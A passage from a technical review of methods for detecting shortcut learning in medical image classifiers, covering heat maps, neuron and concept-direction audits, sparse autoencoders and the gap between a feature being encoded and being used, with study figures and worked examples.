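Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether heat maps could alert an auditor who has only images without the artifact. On such images, they compared the maps of a network that relied on the tag with those of a clean network. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They concluded that the maps would not alert the auditor. The lower figures are hard to interpret. They mean that the maps differed considerably, but two clean networks might also produce different maps, and the auditor couldn't tell from a difference alone that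 a tag was the cause.

The team then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Information shown | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
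|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps lowered the median rating of the flawed classifier from 4 to 3, so they seem to have made participants more cautious. But participants who saw them did not clearly reject the classifier, even when they knew what kind of problem to look for. Only those who knew about possible shortcuts and also saw concept scores clearly rejected it. These scores come from concept directions, which represent properties such as "tag present" in a network's activations.

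This experiment is good evidence against relying on an untrained reader and a gradient map. It is weaker evidence about radiologists, who know what belongs in an X-ray and might find a highlighted hospital tag suspicious. It also did not include Grad-CAM or LRP.

### Do the maps contain information that people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations may contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether a network relied on a shortcut. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and reserved 30 of each for the final test.

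On images of simple shapes, the classifier classified heat maps correctly 80% of the time when the artifact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise across the image. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The classifier could often identify a flawed network from an image without the artifact. For images of the class linked to the artifact, its accuracy was between 84% and 90%.

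The maps evidently contained useful information, but the experiment doesn't show how to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same artifact as the test networks, and an auditor who could assemble such a collection would already know which artifact to look for.

### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on a medical task. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom of the image to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased patients' training images. The test images had the artifact in the same proportion. The AUROC rose with that proportion and almost reached 1.

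To judge the maps, the team used only images whose predicted label changed when they added or removed the artifact. They measured what share of the artifact's pixels were among the 10% that the heat map ranked highest. A random ranking would score about 0.1. They also checked whether the map changed when the prediction did.

Of the five methods applied to an ordinary network, SHAP did best. It was excellent at finding tags but much worse at finding the lines, probably because it hides pixels in groups, and a group can cover a small tag more completely than a long thin line. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artifact, much as Adebayo and colleagues had found.

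Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, had the most balanced performance. For each disease, it generates a map of the changes that would make the image look like the opposite class, and a simple readout makes the diagnosis from these maps. It was the only method that highlighted the vertical lines in a way people could readily understand.

In a later experiment, *Attri-Net* (2024) added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to images of patients with enlarged hearts. The tag was clearly legible in the model's summary of what it had learned about that disease, so a reader could notice it without already knowing about it. However, the method works only for a developer willing to use Attri-Net, and it doesn't help an auditor inspect an existing product.

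Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks, and their evidence supports this for small, localized artifacts. But they knew where each artifact was and selected images on which it mattered, so they did not test whether someone would discover it unaided. They named studies with human readers as the next step.

### When a network learns to produce better-looking maps

If a map highlights the wrong region, a developer can train the network so that the map highlights the right one. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this training also changes how the network makes decisions. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, and a colour tint over the whole image.

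Some of their training methods penalized heat maps that highlighted anything outside the clothing, or rewarded maps that matched its outline. On average, these increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Another method also trained the network on images that showed only the clothing. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with the clearest gains when the shortcut was a square or a background. It helped less with the tint, which also covered the clothing.

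A reassuring heat map is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the right features, especially if the developer trained the network to produce such maps. Clinicians had also approved the heat maps of the Parkinson's classifier described in the previous section, but its accuracy dropped at new sites.

### Comparing many maps instead of reading one

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* proposes OSCAR, a method that tests whether a disease classifier uses the same image regions as a network trained to recognize an attribute such as the patient's sex. The method doesn't require a person to judge individual maps, and it could reveal a shortcut that people cannot see in the image.

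OSCAR compares three networks: the disease classifier under audit, an attribute network that predicts sex, and a reference network that predicts the disease after training on data balanced by sex. The auditor makes heat maps for all three on the same test images and divides each image into regions. For each map, the software averages the importance within each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then uses each region's median rank across all the images to produce one overall ranking per network.

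The disease classifier and the attribute network may agree simply because both look at the centre of the chest. OSCAR therefore uses the reference network's ranking to predict each of the other two with a straight-line fit, and keeps the errors, e. The result is a *partial correlation*:

ρ = corr( e_disease, e_sex )

If the lower corners of the image rank much higher than the reference ranking predicts for both the disease classifier and the attribute network, they push ρ towards 1. Plotting each region's contribution to ρ shows where the suspected shortcut is.

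The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They made each label correlate strongly with sex in the training data. In the chest X-rays, for example, the two common combinations of disease and sex had 4,975 images each and the two rare ones had 25 each. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for faces, between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans.

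As the team added more of the rare combinations to the training data, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, approaching zero for chest X-rays and becoming negative for faces. But a simple classifier predicted sex from the activations of one of the chest X-ray networks almost equally well throughout, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the most unbalanced training data and 0.91 for balanced data. OSCAR therefore tracked the change in behaviour better than decodability did.

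To check the locations, the team reduced the influence of regions linked to sex and increased that of regions linked to the task. For one network trained on faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. The same adjustments in shuffled locations gave an average of 21.1%, so the locations mattered. The results were much weaker for chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other. The researchers suggest this is because fluid does not always appear in the same place and signs of sex are spread across the image.

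OSCAR still depends on the quality of the heat maps, and most of its experiments used Grad-CAM, which had done poorly in Sun and colleagues' test. Averaging over many images can remove random errors but not a consistent bias. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each patient. Assuming this is reasonable for chest X-rays but not for photographs of moles taken from different angles.

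The statistical test probably also overstates the significance of the correlation. It shuffles the regions to estimate how often such a strong correlation would arise by chance, which treats them as independent. But neighbouring regions share information, because Grad-CAM on ResNet50, one of the networks tested, produces only 49 separate values for images of this size, and the team divided the faces and X-rays into at least 64 regions. The true p-values are therefore likely to be larger. The fall in correlation as the data became more balanced is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this test.

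A high correlation also doesn't prove reliance on the shortcut, since two networks can use the same region for different reasons. The reference network helps rule this out only if it doesn't use the shortcut much itself. Training the reference network requires enough balanced data, and training the attribute network requires a record of each patient's sex. OSCAR can therefore test a suspected shortcut that people can't see, but it can't reveal one that nobody has thought to record.

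## Inspecting neurons, directions and sparse features

Heat maps don't show which property of a region the network responded to. To find out, an auditor can inspect single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, or sparse features that a second network extracts from the first network's activations.

### Neurons

The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top twenty all contain a ruler, the neuron probably responds to rulers. But a neuron can be very active without affecting the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues therefore also select the images in which the neuron contributed most to the score of a chosen class, measured by a method such as relevance propagation. A ruler neuron that the readout doesn't use would have little relevance in any image.

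Neurons are often hard to interpret because a layer may represent more properties than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a ruler activates the first, ink activates the second, and hair activates both. The layer can then represent three properties, but the images that activate the first neuron most strongly will be a mixture of rulers and hair. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and they call the representation of more properties than neurons *superposition*. Conversely, several neurons may respond to the same artifact, so switching off one of them may change little.

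Le and colleagues devised the *neuron spurious score* to measure how strongly a neuron focuses on a known artifact. For neuron i and image j, they make a Grad-CAM map of the neuron and keep only its brightest region. The mask bᵢⱼ is 1 inside that region and 0 elsewhere, and a second mask mⱼ marks the artifact in the same way. The score is the average share of the bright region that falls on the artifact:

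sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [ Σ bᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σ bᵢⱼ ]

The inner sums run over the pixels. If the bright region covers 100 pixels and 75 of them lie on a coloured patch, that image contributes 0.75. The team averaged over 50 training images and counted scores above 0.7 as high and scores below 0.2 as low.

They applied the score to networks trained on skin images with coloured patches. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the neurons feeding the readout had scores from 0 to 0.8, with an average of 0.40. Some focused on the patch in almost every image and others on the lesion, while those with mid-range scores switched between the two from image to image. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the average was 0.23, and they found no clear set of patch neurons. The transformer recognized only 16% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 37% for ResNet-18, so its lower average doesn't mean that it relied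 less on patches.

Le and colleagues suggest that a transformer combines information from the whole image, so each neuron's map is spread out. That would explain a low score on skin images, where the patch is small. It fits their bird photographs less well, because the artifact there is the background, which usually fills most of the picture. Spread-out maps should therefore score high, but the transformer averaged only 0.14. Another possible explanation is that Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, produces less reliable maps for a transformer's neurons.

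To test whether the high-scoring neurons caused the errors, the team disconnected every ResNet-18 neuron scoring above 0.7 from the readout. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%. It reached 71% when the readout was retrained on data balanced across the groups, and 73% when connections were pruned throughout the network. The average score of the neurons still in use was 0.39 after retraining and 0.18 after pruning. Since the two networks had such different averages but nearly the same accuracy on these lesions, the average score is a poor guide to how much a network relies on the patch.

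Another experiment suggests why removing the patch neurons is so hard. The team found and removed the connections that ResNet-18 could do without when no training image contained a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 57% to 49% without a patch and rose from 37% to 45% with one. The patch now made little difference, but the network was worse at recognizing cancers without one, so the removed connections had probably carried information about both patches and cancer.

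### Directions

A property that is spread over many neurons may still be easy to read from their combined activations. To find rulers, an auditor collects some images with rulers and some without, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights, one for each neuron, form the concept direction h. Any other image with activations a then gets the score

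s = h · a = Σₘ hₘ aₘ

If the direction h is (0.8, −0.6), an image with activations (5, 1) scores 3.4 and one with (2, 3) scores −0.2, so the first is more likely to contain a ruler. Inspecting a single neuron is the same as using a direction that is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others.

The best direction for detecting a ruler may differ from the direction in which a ruler changes the activations. Suppose one neuron responds to both rulers and bright skin, while another responds only to bright skin. A good detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the effect of skin, so its direction h is (1, −1). But adding a ruler to an image raises only the first neuron's activation, a change of (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues recommend the detector's direction for finding images that contain an artifact. For removing the artifact's influence, they recommend estimating the direction in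 which it changes the activations. If the artifact is either present or absent, this estimate is the average activation with it minus the average without it, which works as long as the two sets of images are otherwise alike.

An auditor without labelled examples can use standard matrix methods, such as principal component analysis, to propose directions. Someone then has to inspect each direction and decide what it represents, and the set may not include one for the artifact that matters.

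### Searching for outliers in four medical datasets

Fitting a concept direction requires at least a few images known to contain the artifact. Pahde and colleagues therefore start by looking for unusual behaviour in the network. They tested this on four datasets, using both artifacts already present in the data and others they planted in one class.

| Dataset | Size | Natural artifacts | Planted artifact |
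|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 25,331 images | Coloured patches, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir (endoscopy of the gut) | 10,662 images | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of diseased images |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 28,878 images | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
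| PTB-XL (heart tracings) | 21,837 recordings | None studied | Constant signal for one second in 50% of recordings with a thickened heart muscle |

They trained the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer, on each set of images, and a one-dimensional network on the heart tracings.

The search covers one class at a time, because otherwise the groups it finds would mostly match the diagnoses. For every image in the class, relevance propagation computes the relevance of each neuron in an inner layer. The results form a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Comparing rows shows which images the network classified in a similar way, and comparing columns shows which neurons matter for the same images. The software measures the distance between every pair of rows or columns and plots them on a two-dimensional map. A person then inspects the points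 that lie apart from the rest.

Comparing ResNet50's neurons for melanoma revealed a small group of outliers that responded to rulers and another that responded to a bluish tint. The same ruler neurons were outliers for benign keratosis, a harmless growth. For ordinary moles, the outliers included neurons that responded to coloured patches and white hairs.

Spectral Relevance Analysis, which grouped images by ResNet50's heat maps, found the black circle but left the images with rulers scattered. The ruler images clustered together when the team grouped images by the relevance of inner neurons instead.

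Inspecting neurons did not, however, reveal the extra brightness in chest X-rays. No outlying neurons appeared for it in VGG16 or in the transformer. Even when the team picked out the VGG16 neurons that mattered most for the brightened images, a human viewer could not see the brightness in the images that represented those neurons. Comparing images worked much better, because the brightened X-rays formed a clear group.

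An artifact can also be too common to appear as an outlier. Half of the heart tracings in one class contained the planted signal, so those recordings formed a coherent group but not an outlying one. The signal was found with a method that describes each class by several typical patterns of relevance and shows examples of each. One pattern accounted for half of the test recordings and clearly centred on the planted signal. Comparing neurons also revealed the signal.

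These results show that an auditor could find traces of the artifacts, but the test was not blind. The researchers knew what the images contained when they examined the maps, and they do not report how many outliers were harmless. An unusual pattern may be a rare but legitimate sign of disease. For ordinary moles, for example, the search also found a pattern based on red skin, and only a dermatologist could judge whether that is relevant.

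### Finding more images with the same artifact

Once an auditor has a few examples, they can use a concept direction to rank the rest of the dataset. Pahde and colleagues compared this with ranking by the single best neuron, chosen on validation images. They scored both rankings by AUROC and *average precision*. Average precision takes the share of images with the artifact among those ranked so far, at each image that has it, and averages those shares. It falls quickly if many clean images rank near the top, so it is the more demanding measure for a rare artifact. The table gives the results for the third of ResNet50's four blocks of layers.

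| Artifact | AUROC, direction | AUROC, neuron | Average precision, direction | Average precision, neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle (planted) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp (planted) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Brightness (planted) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

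Directions did better throughout this layer, but in the last block, one neuron detected pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the direction. The layer also matters. In VGG16, the AUROC of the pacemaker direction was 0.70 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.98 at the tenth.

The rankings also revealed labeling mistakes. Some images ranked near the top for rulers, pacemakers and skin markers contained the artifact even though the annotators had not recorded it. The table counts each of these as an error, so the true figures for natural artifacts may be somewhat higher. The auditor can correct such labels, refit the direction and repeat the process.

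A direction can also be used to make a heat map of the artifact, by explaining the score s instead of the diagnosis. For the timestamp, up to 74% of the relevance in ResNet50 fell on the correct area. For the black circle, the maps marked only the edge, because the networks had apparently learned to detect that.

### Repair as a check on the finding

Good retrieval shows that an artifact is decodable, but the network may not use it. If a direction represents a shortcut, making the network insensitive to it should improve accuracy on images where the artifact is misleading. Pahde and colleagues tested this by inserting each planted artifact into test images of every class and trying two repairs. One fine-tunes the network with a penalty whenever a change along h would change the score. The other subtracts the artifact's direction from the activations of each new image, without changing the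 network. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy.

| Artifact | Clean images, before | With artifact, before | With artifact, after penalty | With artifact, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | 87% | 28% | 76% | 59% |
| Timestamp | 97% | 62% | 96% | 92% |
| Brightness | 81% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

These large gains are good evidence that the directions captured much of what had caused the network's errors. After the penalty, accuracy on clean images stayed within a percentage point of its original level. Subtraction was less precise and reduced clean accuracy on the endoscopy images from 97% to 83%. In VGG16, it reduced clean accuracy on the skin images from 85% to 42%, so the direction must have overlapped with information the network needed. Subtracting only when the artifact seemed to be present avoided most of this damage.

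Penalizing a direction that detects the artifact well may not remove the shortcut, as the vision transformer shows. Its brightness direction ranked the brightened X-rays perfectly, and after fine-tuning with the penalty, the measured sensitivity to that direction was zero to two decimal places. But accuracy on brightened images rose only from 25% to 31%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 80%. The network was evidently still using the brightness in some other way. The direction may never have covered the whole shortcut, or fine-tuning may have moved part of it elsewhere.

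Pahde and colleagues fitted these directions using the true labels of the planted artifacts, so the repairs test whether a direction represents a known artifact, not whether an auditor would have discovered that artifact.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without any labels. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use the standard form. An encoder turns the activations a, a list of d numbers, into a longer list z of m feature values, and a decoder tries to rebuild a from them:

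z = ReLU( W_enc (a − b_pre) + b_enc )

â = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty on active features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given image. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the few largest features.

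In the two-neuron layer described earlier, an autoencoder with three features could learn one each for rulers, ink and hair. It could represent a hairy image as "ruler plus ink", since hair activates both neurons, but if the directions all have the same length, using the hair feature alone requires less total feature activity. However, an image with both a ruler and ink would produce the same activations, so the autoencoder would represent it as hair too. Exact coincidences are less likely in real layers, which have hundreds of neurons, but the method always relies on the assumption that the representation with the least total activity is the right one.

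### Muting the features linked to a coloured patch

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used sparse features to try to reduce a classifier's reliance on the coloured patches in skin images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations that feed the readout. Using a small set of labelled images, they calculated how strongly each feature's activation correlated with the presence of a patch. They then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the original readout.

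With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, ResNet50's worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9%, and its average accuracy from 71.6% to 83.0%. The results were almost the same when the labelled images showed only benign lesions, with and without patches. This is reassuring because a feature that responds to benign lesions in general would not be correlated with patches in that set.

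Le and colleagues gained only three points by disconnecting neurons, which suggests that sparse features separate the patch from the lesion better than neurons do. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different networks and different criteria for choosing what to switch off. AlexNet, an older network, also improved much less, from 38.6% to 58.9% with 200 labelled images per group. Retraining its readout on the same images gave 66.1%.

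As Ahsan and colleagues muted more features, accuracy rose sharply and then stayed level until they had muted over 70% of them. Most features were therefore unnecessary for the task or duplicated others, which makes it harder to say what the muting removed. The team did not mute an equal number of randomly chosen features for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones.

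### Looking for chest drains without drain labels

Sparse features may be most useful when nobody has labelled the artifact. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on pneumothorax and chest drains in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their 1,152 training X-rays came from different patients. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the training labels matched the drain as well as the disease. They trained a linear readout on an existing radiology encoder, RAD-DINO, which they left unchanged. The readout's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data.

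The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the encoder's output and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. For each feature, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the five training X-rays that most activated the feature, with the active regions highlighted. Without access to drain labels, the model described what it saw and scored the feature from 0 to 10.

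The researchers gave the language model two prompts. In one, they said that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. This prompt yielded 24 features with a score of at least 8. In the other, they didn't mention drains and asked for anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax but might go along with it, giving medical devices, text and image borders as examples. This prompt yielded 38 features, including some for heart-monitor leads, printed text and the black strip at the edge of an image. Only 18 features were on both lists.

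To turn each list into a direction, the team scored another 600 X-rays by how strongly they activated the chosen features. Among the diseased and the healthy patients separately, they treated the top 40% as having the artifact and the bottom 40% as lacking it, then subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. They also added other directions in which the two sets differed. Finally, they retrained the readout on the original X-rays with a penalty for relying on any of these directions.

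Several repaired readouts matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains enter the chest at different places and angles. For both prompts, the eight directions together also contained almost all of the direction that the team had calculated from real drain labels, with an overlap of 0.98 out of a possible 1. Eight random directions among the encoder's 768 dimensions would typically give about 0.10. This overlap is strong evidence that the search found the drain, regardless of how well the repaired readouts performed.

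The accuracy figures are much less certain. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain, so the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. If the classifier is right for 14 of the 25 patients in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 37% to 73%. The experiment therefore can't show that a repaired readout is better than balanced training. A classifier that is right for little more than half of its worst group would also be useless in a clinic.

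The team needed drain labels for two steps of the search. They used the labels to select the 600 X-rays, so that half of the diseased patients and half of the healthy ones had drains. They also needed them to choose the settings, which they did by worst-group accuracy on validation images. An auditor with only the original 1,152 X-rays could have listed the suspicious features but not made the repair.

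Choosing candidates by their association with the diagnosis also made the task easier. In these data, a feature that tracked drains also tracked the disease perfectly, so it was bound to rank near the top. If drains had been only slightly more common among the diseased, the drain features might have fallen outside the 120 candidates, and the language model would not have received them.

### Naming features, and features that are missing or mixed

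The language model saw the same images with both prompts, but of the features selected with either prompt, more than half were selected with only one. The result of such an audit therefore depends partly on the question and on which person or model answers it.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a method for naming neurons and other components without a person having to interpret them. It represents each component in the shared image-and-text space of a model such as CLIP. An auditor can test a suspicion by searching for the components closest to a word such as "ruler", or have the software label every component and look for labels that have no place in a diagnosis, which could reveal a shortcut the auditor did not suspect. Both uses depend on how well CLIP represents medical images. The paper uses the method to compare a melanoma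 classifier with the ABCDE rule, by which doctors judge a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. It also traces components tied to spurious correlations back to the training images behind them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can name sparse features automatically. They trained autoencoders on two encoders' activations for 909,873 CT and MRI images. MedGemma, a language model that can read medical images, described 100 features from each encoder. A separate copy of MedGemma then had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 70 features from one encoder and 83 from the other, where guessing would give 20. But these were the features that looked most coherent, and no radiologist checked the names. The dataset also excluded scans showing disease,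 so the study doesn't show how well the method would name a tumour or a drain.

Wesp and colleagues also ran a control using an encoder with random weights. Autoencoders reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variance in its activations, even though those activations had little to do with anatomy. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may still lack a feature for some artifacts. Renzulli and colleagues used a dictionary of 8,192 features to study MedCLIP, an encoder for chest X-rays. The dictionary reproduced 98% of the variance in the activations, but a faint artifact could be in the remaining 2%. About 30% of the features never became active. An artifact can also be split among many features, as the drain was in the experiment by Fel and colleagues, so an auditor who finds and mutes one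 of them may wrongly conclude that the artifact has little effect.

Renzulli and colleagues also used MedGemma to name the features and then to identify which images in a new set matched each name. Its accuracy was above 70% (chance is 50%) for 21 distinct sparse features but for only two of MedCLIP's own neurons. The autoencoder had an advantage in this count because it had 16 times as many features as MedCLIP had neurons, but the distribution of accuracies, which accounts for this difference, was also better for the sparse features.

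Some such features represent medical devices. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) found features for the placement of lines and tubes in MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports. In MedCLIP, however, none of the 21 best-named features describes a device alone. Four combine a device with a disease, and one of these describes a severe pneumothorax with several lines or tubes in place. This feature may respond to both the pneumothorax and the devices, or it may respond to only one, and MedGemma may have mentioned the other because the two occur together in the images it saw. If a classifier relied on this feature, an auditor could not tell from the feature's name whether the classifier had detected the collapsed lung or the treatment.

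## Comparing internal and behavioral evidence: features that are present but not used

The main attraction of internal inspection is that it might reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. The argument for it has four premises:

1. To test a model's outputs, an auditor must already suspect a particular feature.
2. An auditor can list a model's internal features without suspecting any of them.
3. An expert or a language model can recognize a spurious feature on the list.
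4. If someone recognizes a spurious feature inside a model, the model uses it.

If all four were true, an auditor could find unsuspected shortcuts just by reading the list. The first three are partly true. The fourth is not true in general, but an auditor can test whether it holds for a particular feature.

### Finding an unsuspected feature

An auditor has to think of ink as a possible shortcut before pasting it into images or comparing marked with unmarked lesions. But some output tests don't require a suspected shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists *error auditing*, in which someone searches a model's mistakes for a common property, and *algorithmic measurement*, in which software searches for groups of images that the model handles badly. An auditor can also test the model at another hospital, or show dermatologists generated image pairs as DeGrave and colleagues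 did, without suspecting a particular shortcut.

Error auditing works only if the shortcut causes mistakes in the test images. If every melanoma in the test set has ink and no benign lesion does, a classifier that relies entirely on ink makes no mistakes, so there are no errors to audit. A drop in accuracy at another hospital shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Internal inspection therefore has an advantage when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data, though generated image pairs can help there too.

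The weakness of a list of internal features is that the shortcut may not be on it. When Pahde and colleagues searched for unusual neurons, they missed the brightness they had added to X-rays. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, reduce this problem by building a classifier whose score is a sum of listed parts. It uses an existing encoder and 144 learned concepts, each of which adds evidence for one or more diagnoses. The software then groups the concepts into four to six axes, each of which contrasts two sets of diagnoses:

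ℓₖ(x) = Σⱼ sⱼₖ(x) + bₖ

Here ℓₖ(x) is the score for diagnosis k, sⱼₖ(x) is the contribution of axis j, and bₖ is a constant. If the classifier uses a shortcut, the sum must include the evidence from it.

To test this, the team drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions in a training set. The dot's influence spread over 12 of the 144 concepts, and these differed between training runs, so someone reading the concepts one by one could have missed it. After the grouping, one end of a single axis held 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma. Removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0% on test images with the dot on the wrong lesions. When the dot was on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, accuracy rose only from 75.3% to 80.5%, less than half of the accuracy lost to the dot. The method works only for classifiers built this way, so it can't be used on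 another company's finished product.

Someone must then recognize the suspicious entries on the list. MedSigLIP, a medical image-and-text model, ranked "a green dot" above the clinical terms as a name for that end of the axis, but the phrase had to be in its fixed set of candidate names already. On the original skin images, Huang and colleagues could check five automatically chosen names against structures that dermatologists had marked, and four were right. The wrong name was for the axis an auditor would most need to understand, the one that tracked how doctors had confirmed the diagnosis.

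Some features are also only partly spurious. Pahde and colleagues warn that a melanoma classifier may represent the colours of a lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. Fel and colleagues used a language model to flag spurious features on a scale from 0 to 10. A mixed feature would probably score near the middle of that scale, which was also used for neutral features.

These mistakes matter less if the aim is only to find possible shortcuts to test further, because a false lead wastes little more than time. But a shortcut that nobody recognizes stays hidden.

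### Why a model may not use a feature it contains

The fourth premise conflates three things. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for recognizing drones' intent, distinguishes them. A layer *encodes* a property if its activations carry any information about it. The property is *decodable* if a chosen type of readout can recover it with few enough errors. The classifier *uses* the property if changing the property's value changes the output.

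Encoding doesn't guarantee decodability. Suppose half of all lesions have ink, and a layer's activations allow at best 60% accuracy in guessing which ones. The layer encodes ink, but no readout can recover it reliably. Decodability doesn't guarantee use either, as a layer with only two activations can show. One activation represents signs of melanoma in the lesion, the other represents ink, and the readout computes

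output = 2 × lesion + 0 × ink

An image with ink has activations (3, 1) and gets an output of 6. Without the ink, its activations are (3, 0) and the output is still 6. Ink is perfectly decodable from the second activation, but changing it does not affect the output.

An audit with concept directions can still raise an alarm. Suppose the auditor's example images with ink have average activations of (4, 4), and those without ink have (1, 0). The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. The auditor takes this as the ink direction and computes how sensitive the output is to it:

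2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2

This suggests that the classifier relies on ink, but all of the 1.2 comes from the lesion. The images with ink happened to show more obvious melanomas, so the direction includes that difference too. If the average lesion activation had been the same in both sets, the direction would have been (0, 1) and the sensitivity zero.

The same mistake can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the output is 4 × lesion + 3 × ink. If ink tends to appear with less obvious melanomas in the example images, the fitted direction might be (−0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, even though the classifier relies on ink.

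Trained networks can also encode features that they do not use for their main task, as happened in an experiment on synthetic brain scans cited in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*.

A defender of the fourth premise could reply that training tends to remove what a network doesn't need, so a feature that remains probably matters. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this from simulated images. Properties that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the label accounted for 72% to 84% of the measured importance two layers before the output, 32% to 46% one layer before it, and 1% to 2% at the output itself. Finding a feature near the output is therefore better evidence that the network uses it than finding it in an earlier layer. The reply is weaker for general-purpose encoders, because they weren't trained to make the diagnosis.

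An auditor can also switch the feature off and see whether the output changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) treats this test as necessary even when a sparse feature matches the right property perfectly, because the match is only a correlation. But a null result can mislead. In one check, steering a feature in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because the network replaces negative outputs with zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing eight selected features one at a time never changed an aircraft classifier's answer. Blurring the image had a larger effect, which suggests that the evidence was spread over many features.

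### How ICON divides up a layer

Rane and colleagues designed ICON to avoid the kind of false alarm in the two-activation example. A *linear probe*, the usual tool, tests whether a simple classifier can read one property from a layer. ICON instead estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each property explains, after accounting for the other properties and the diagnosis. The auditor needs a trained network and an auditing dataset with labels for the diagnosis and every property of interest. The method has four steps:

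1. The software rescales every property, the diagnosis and every neuron's activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
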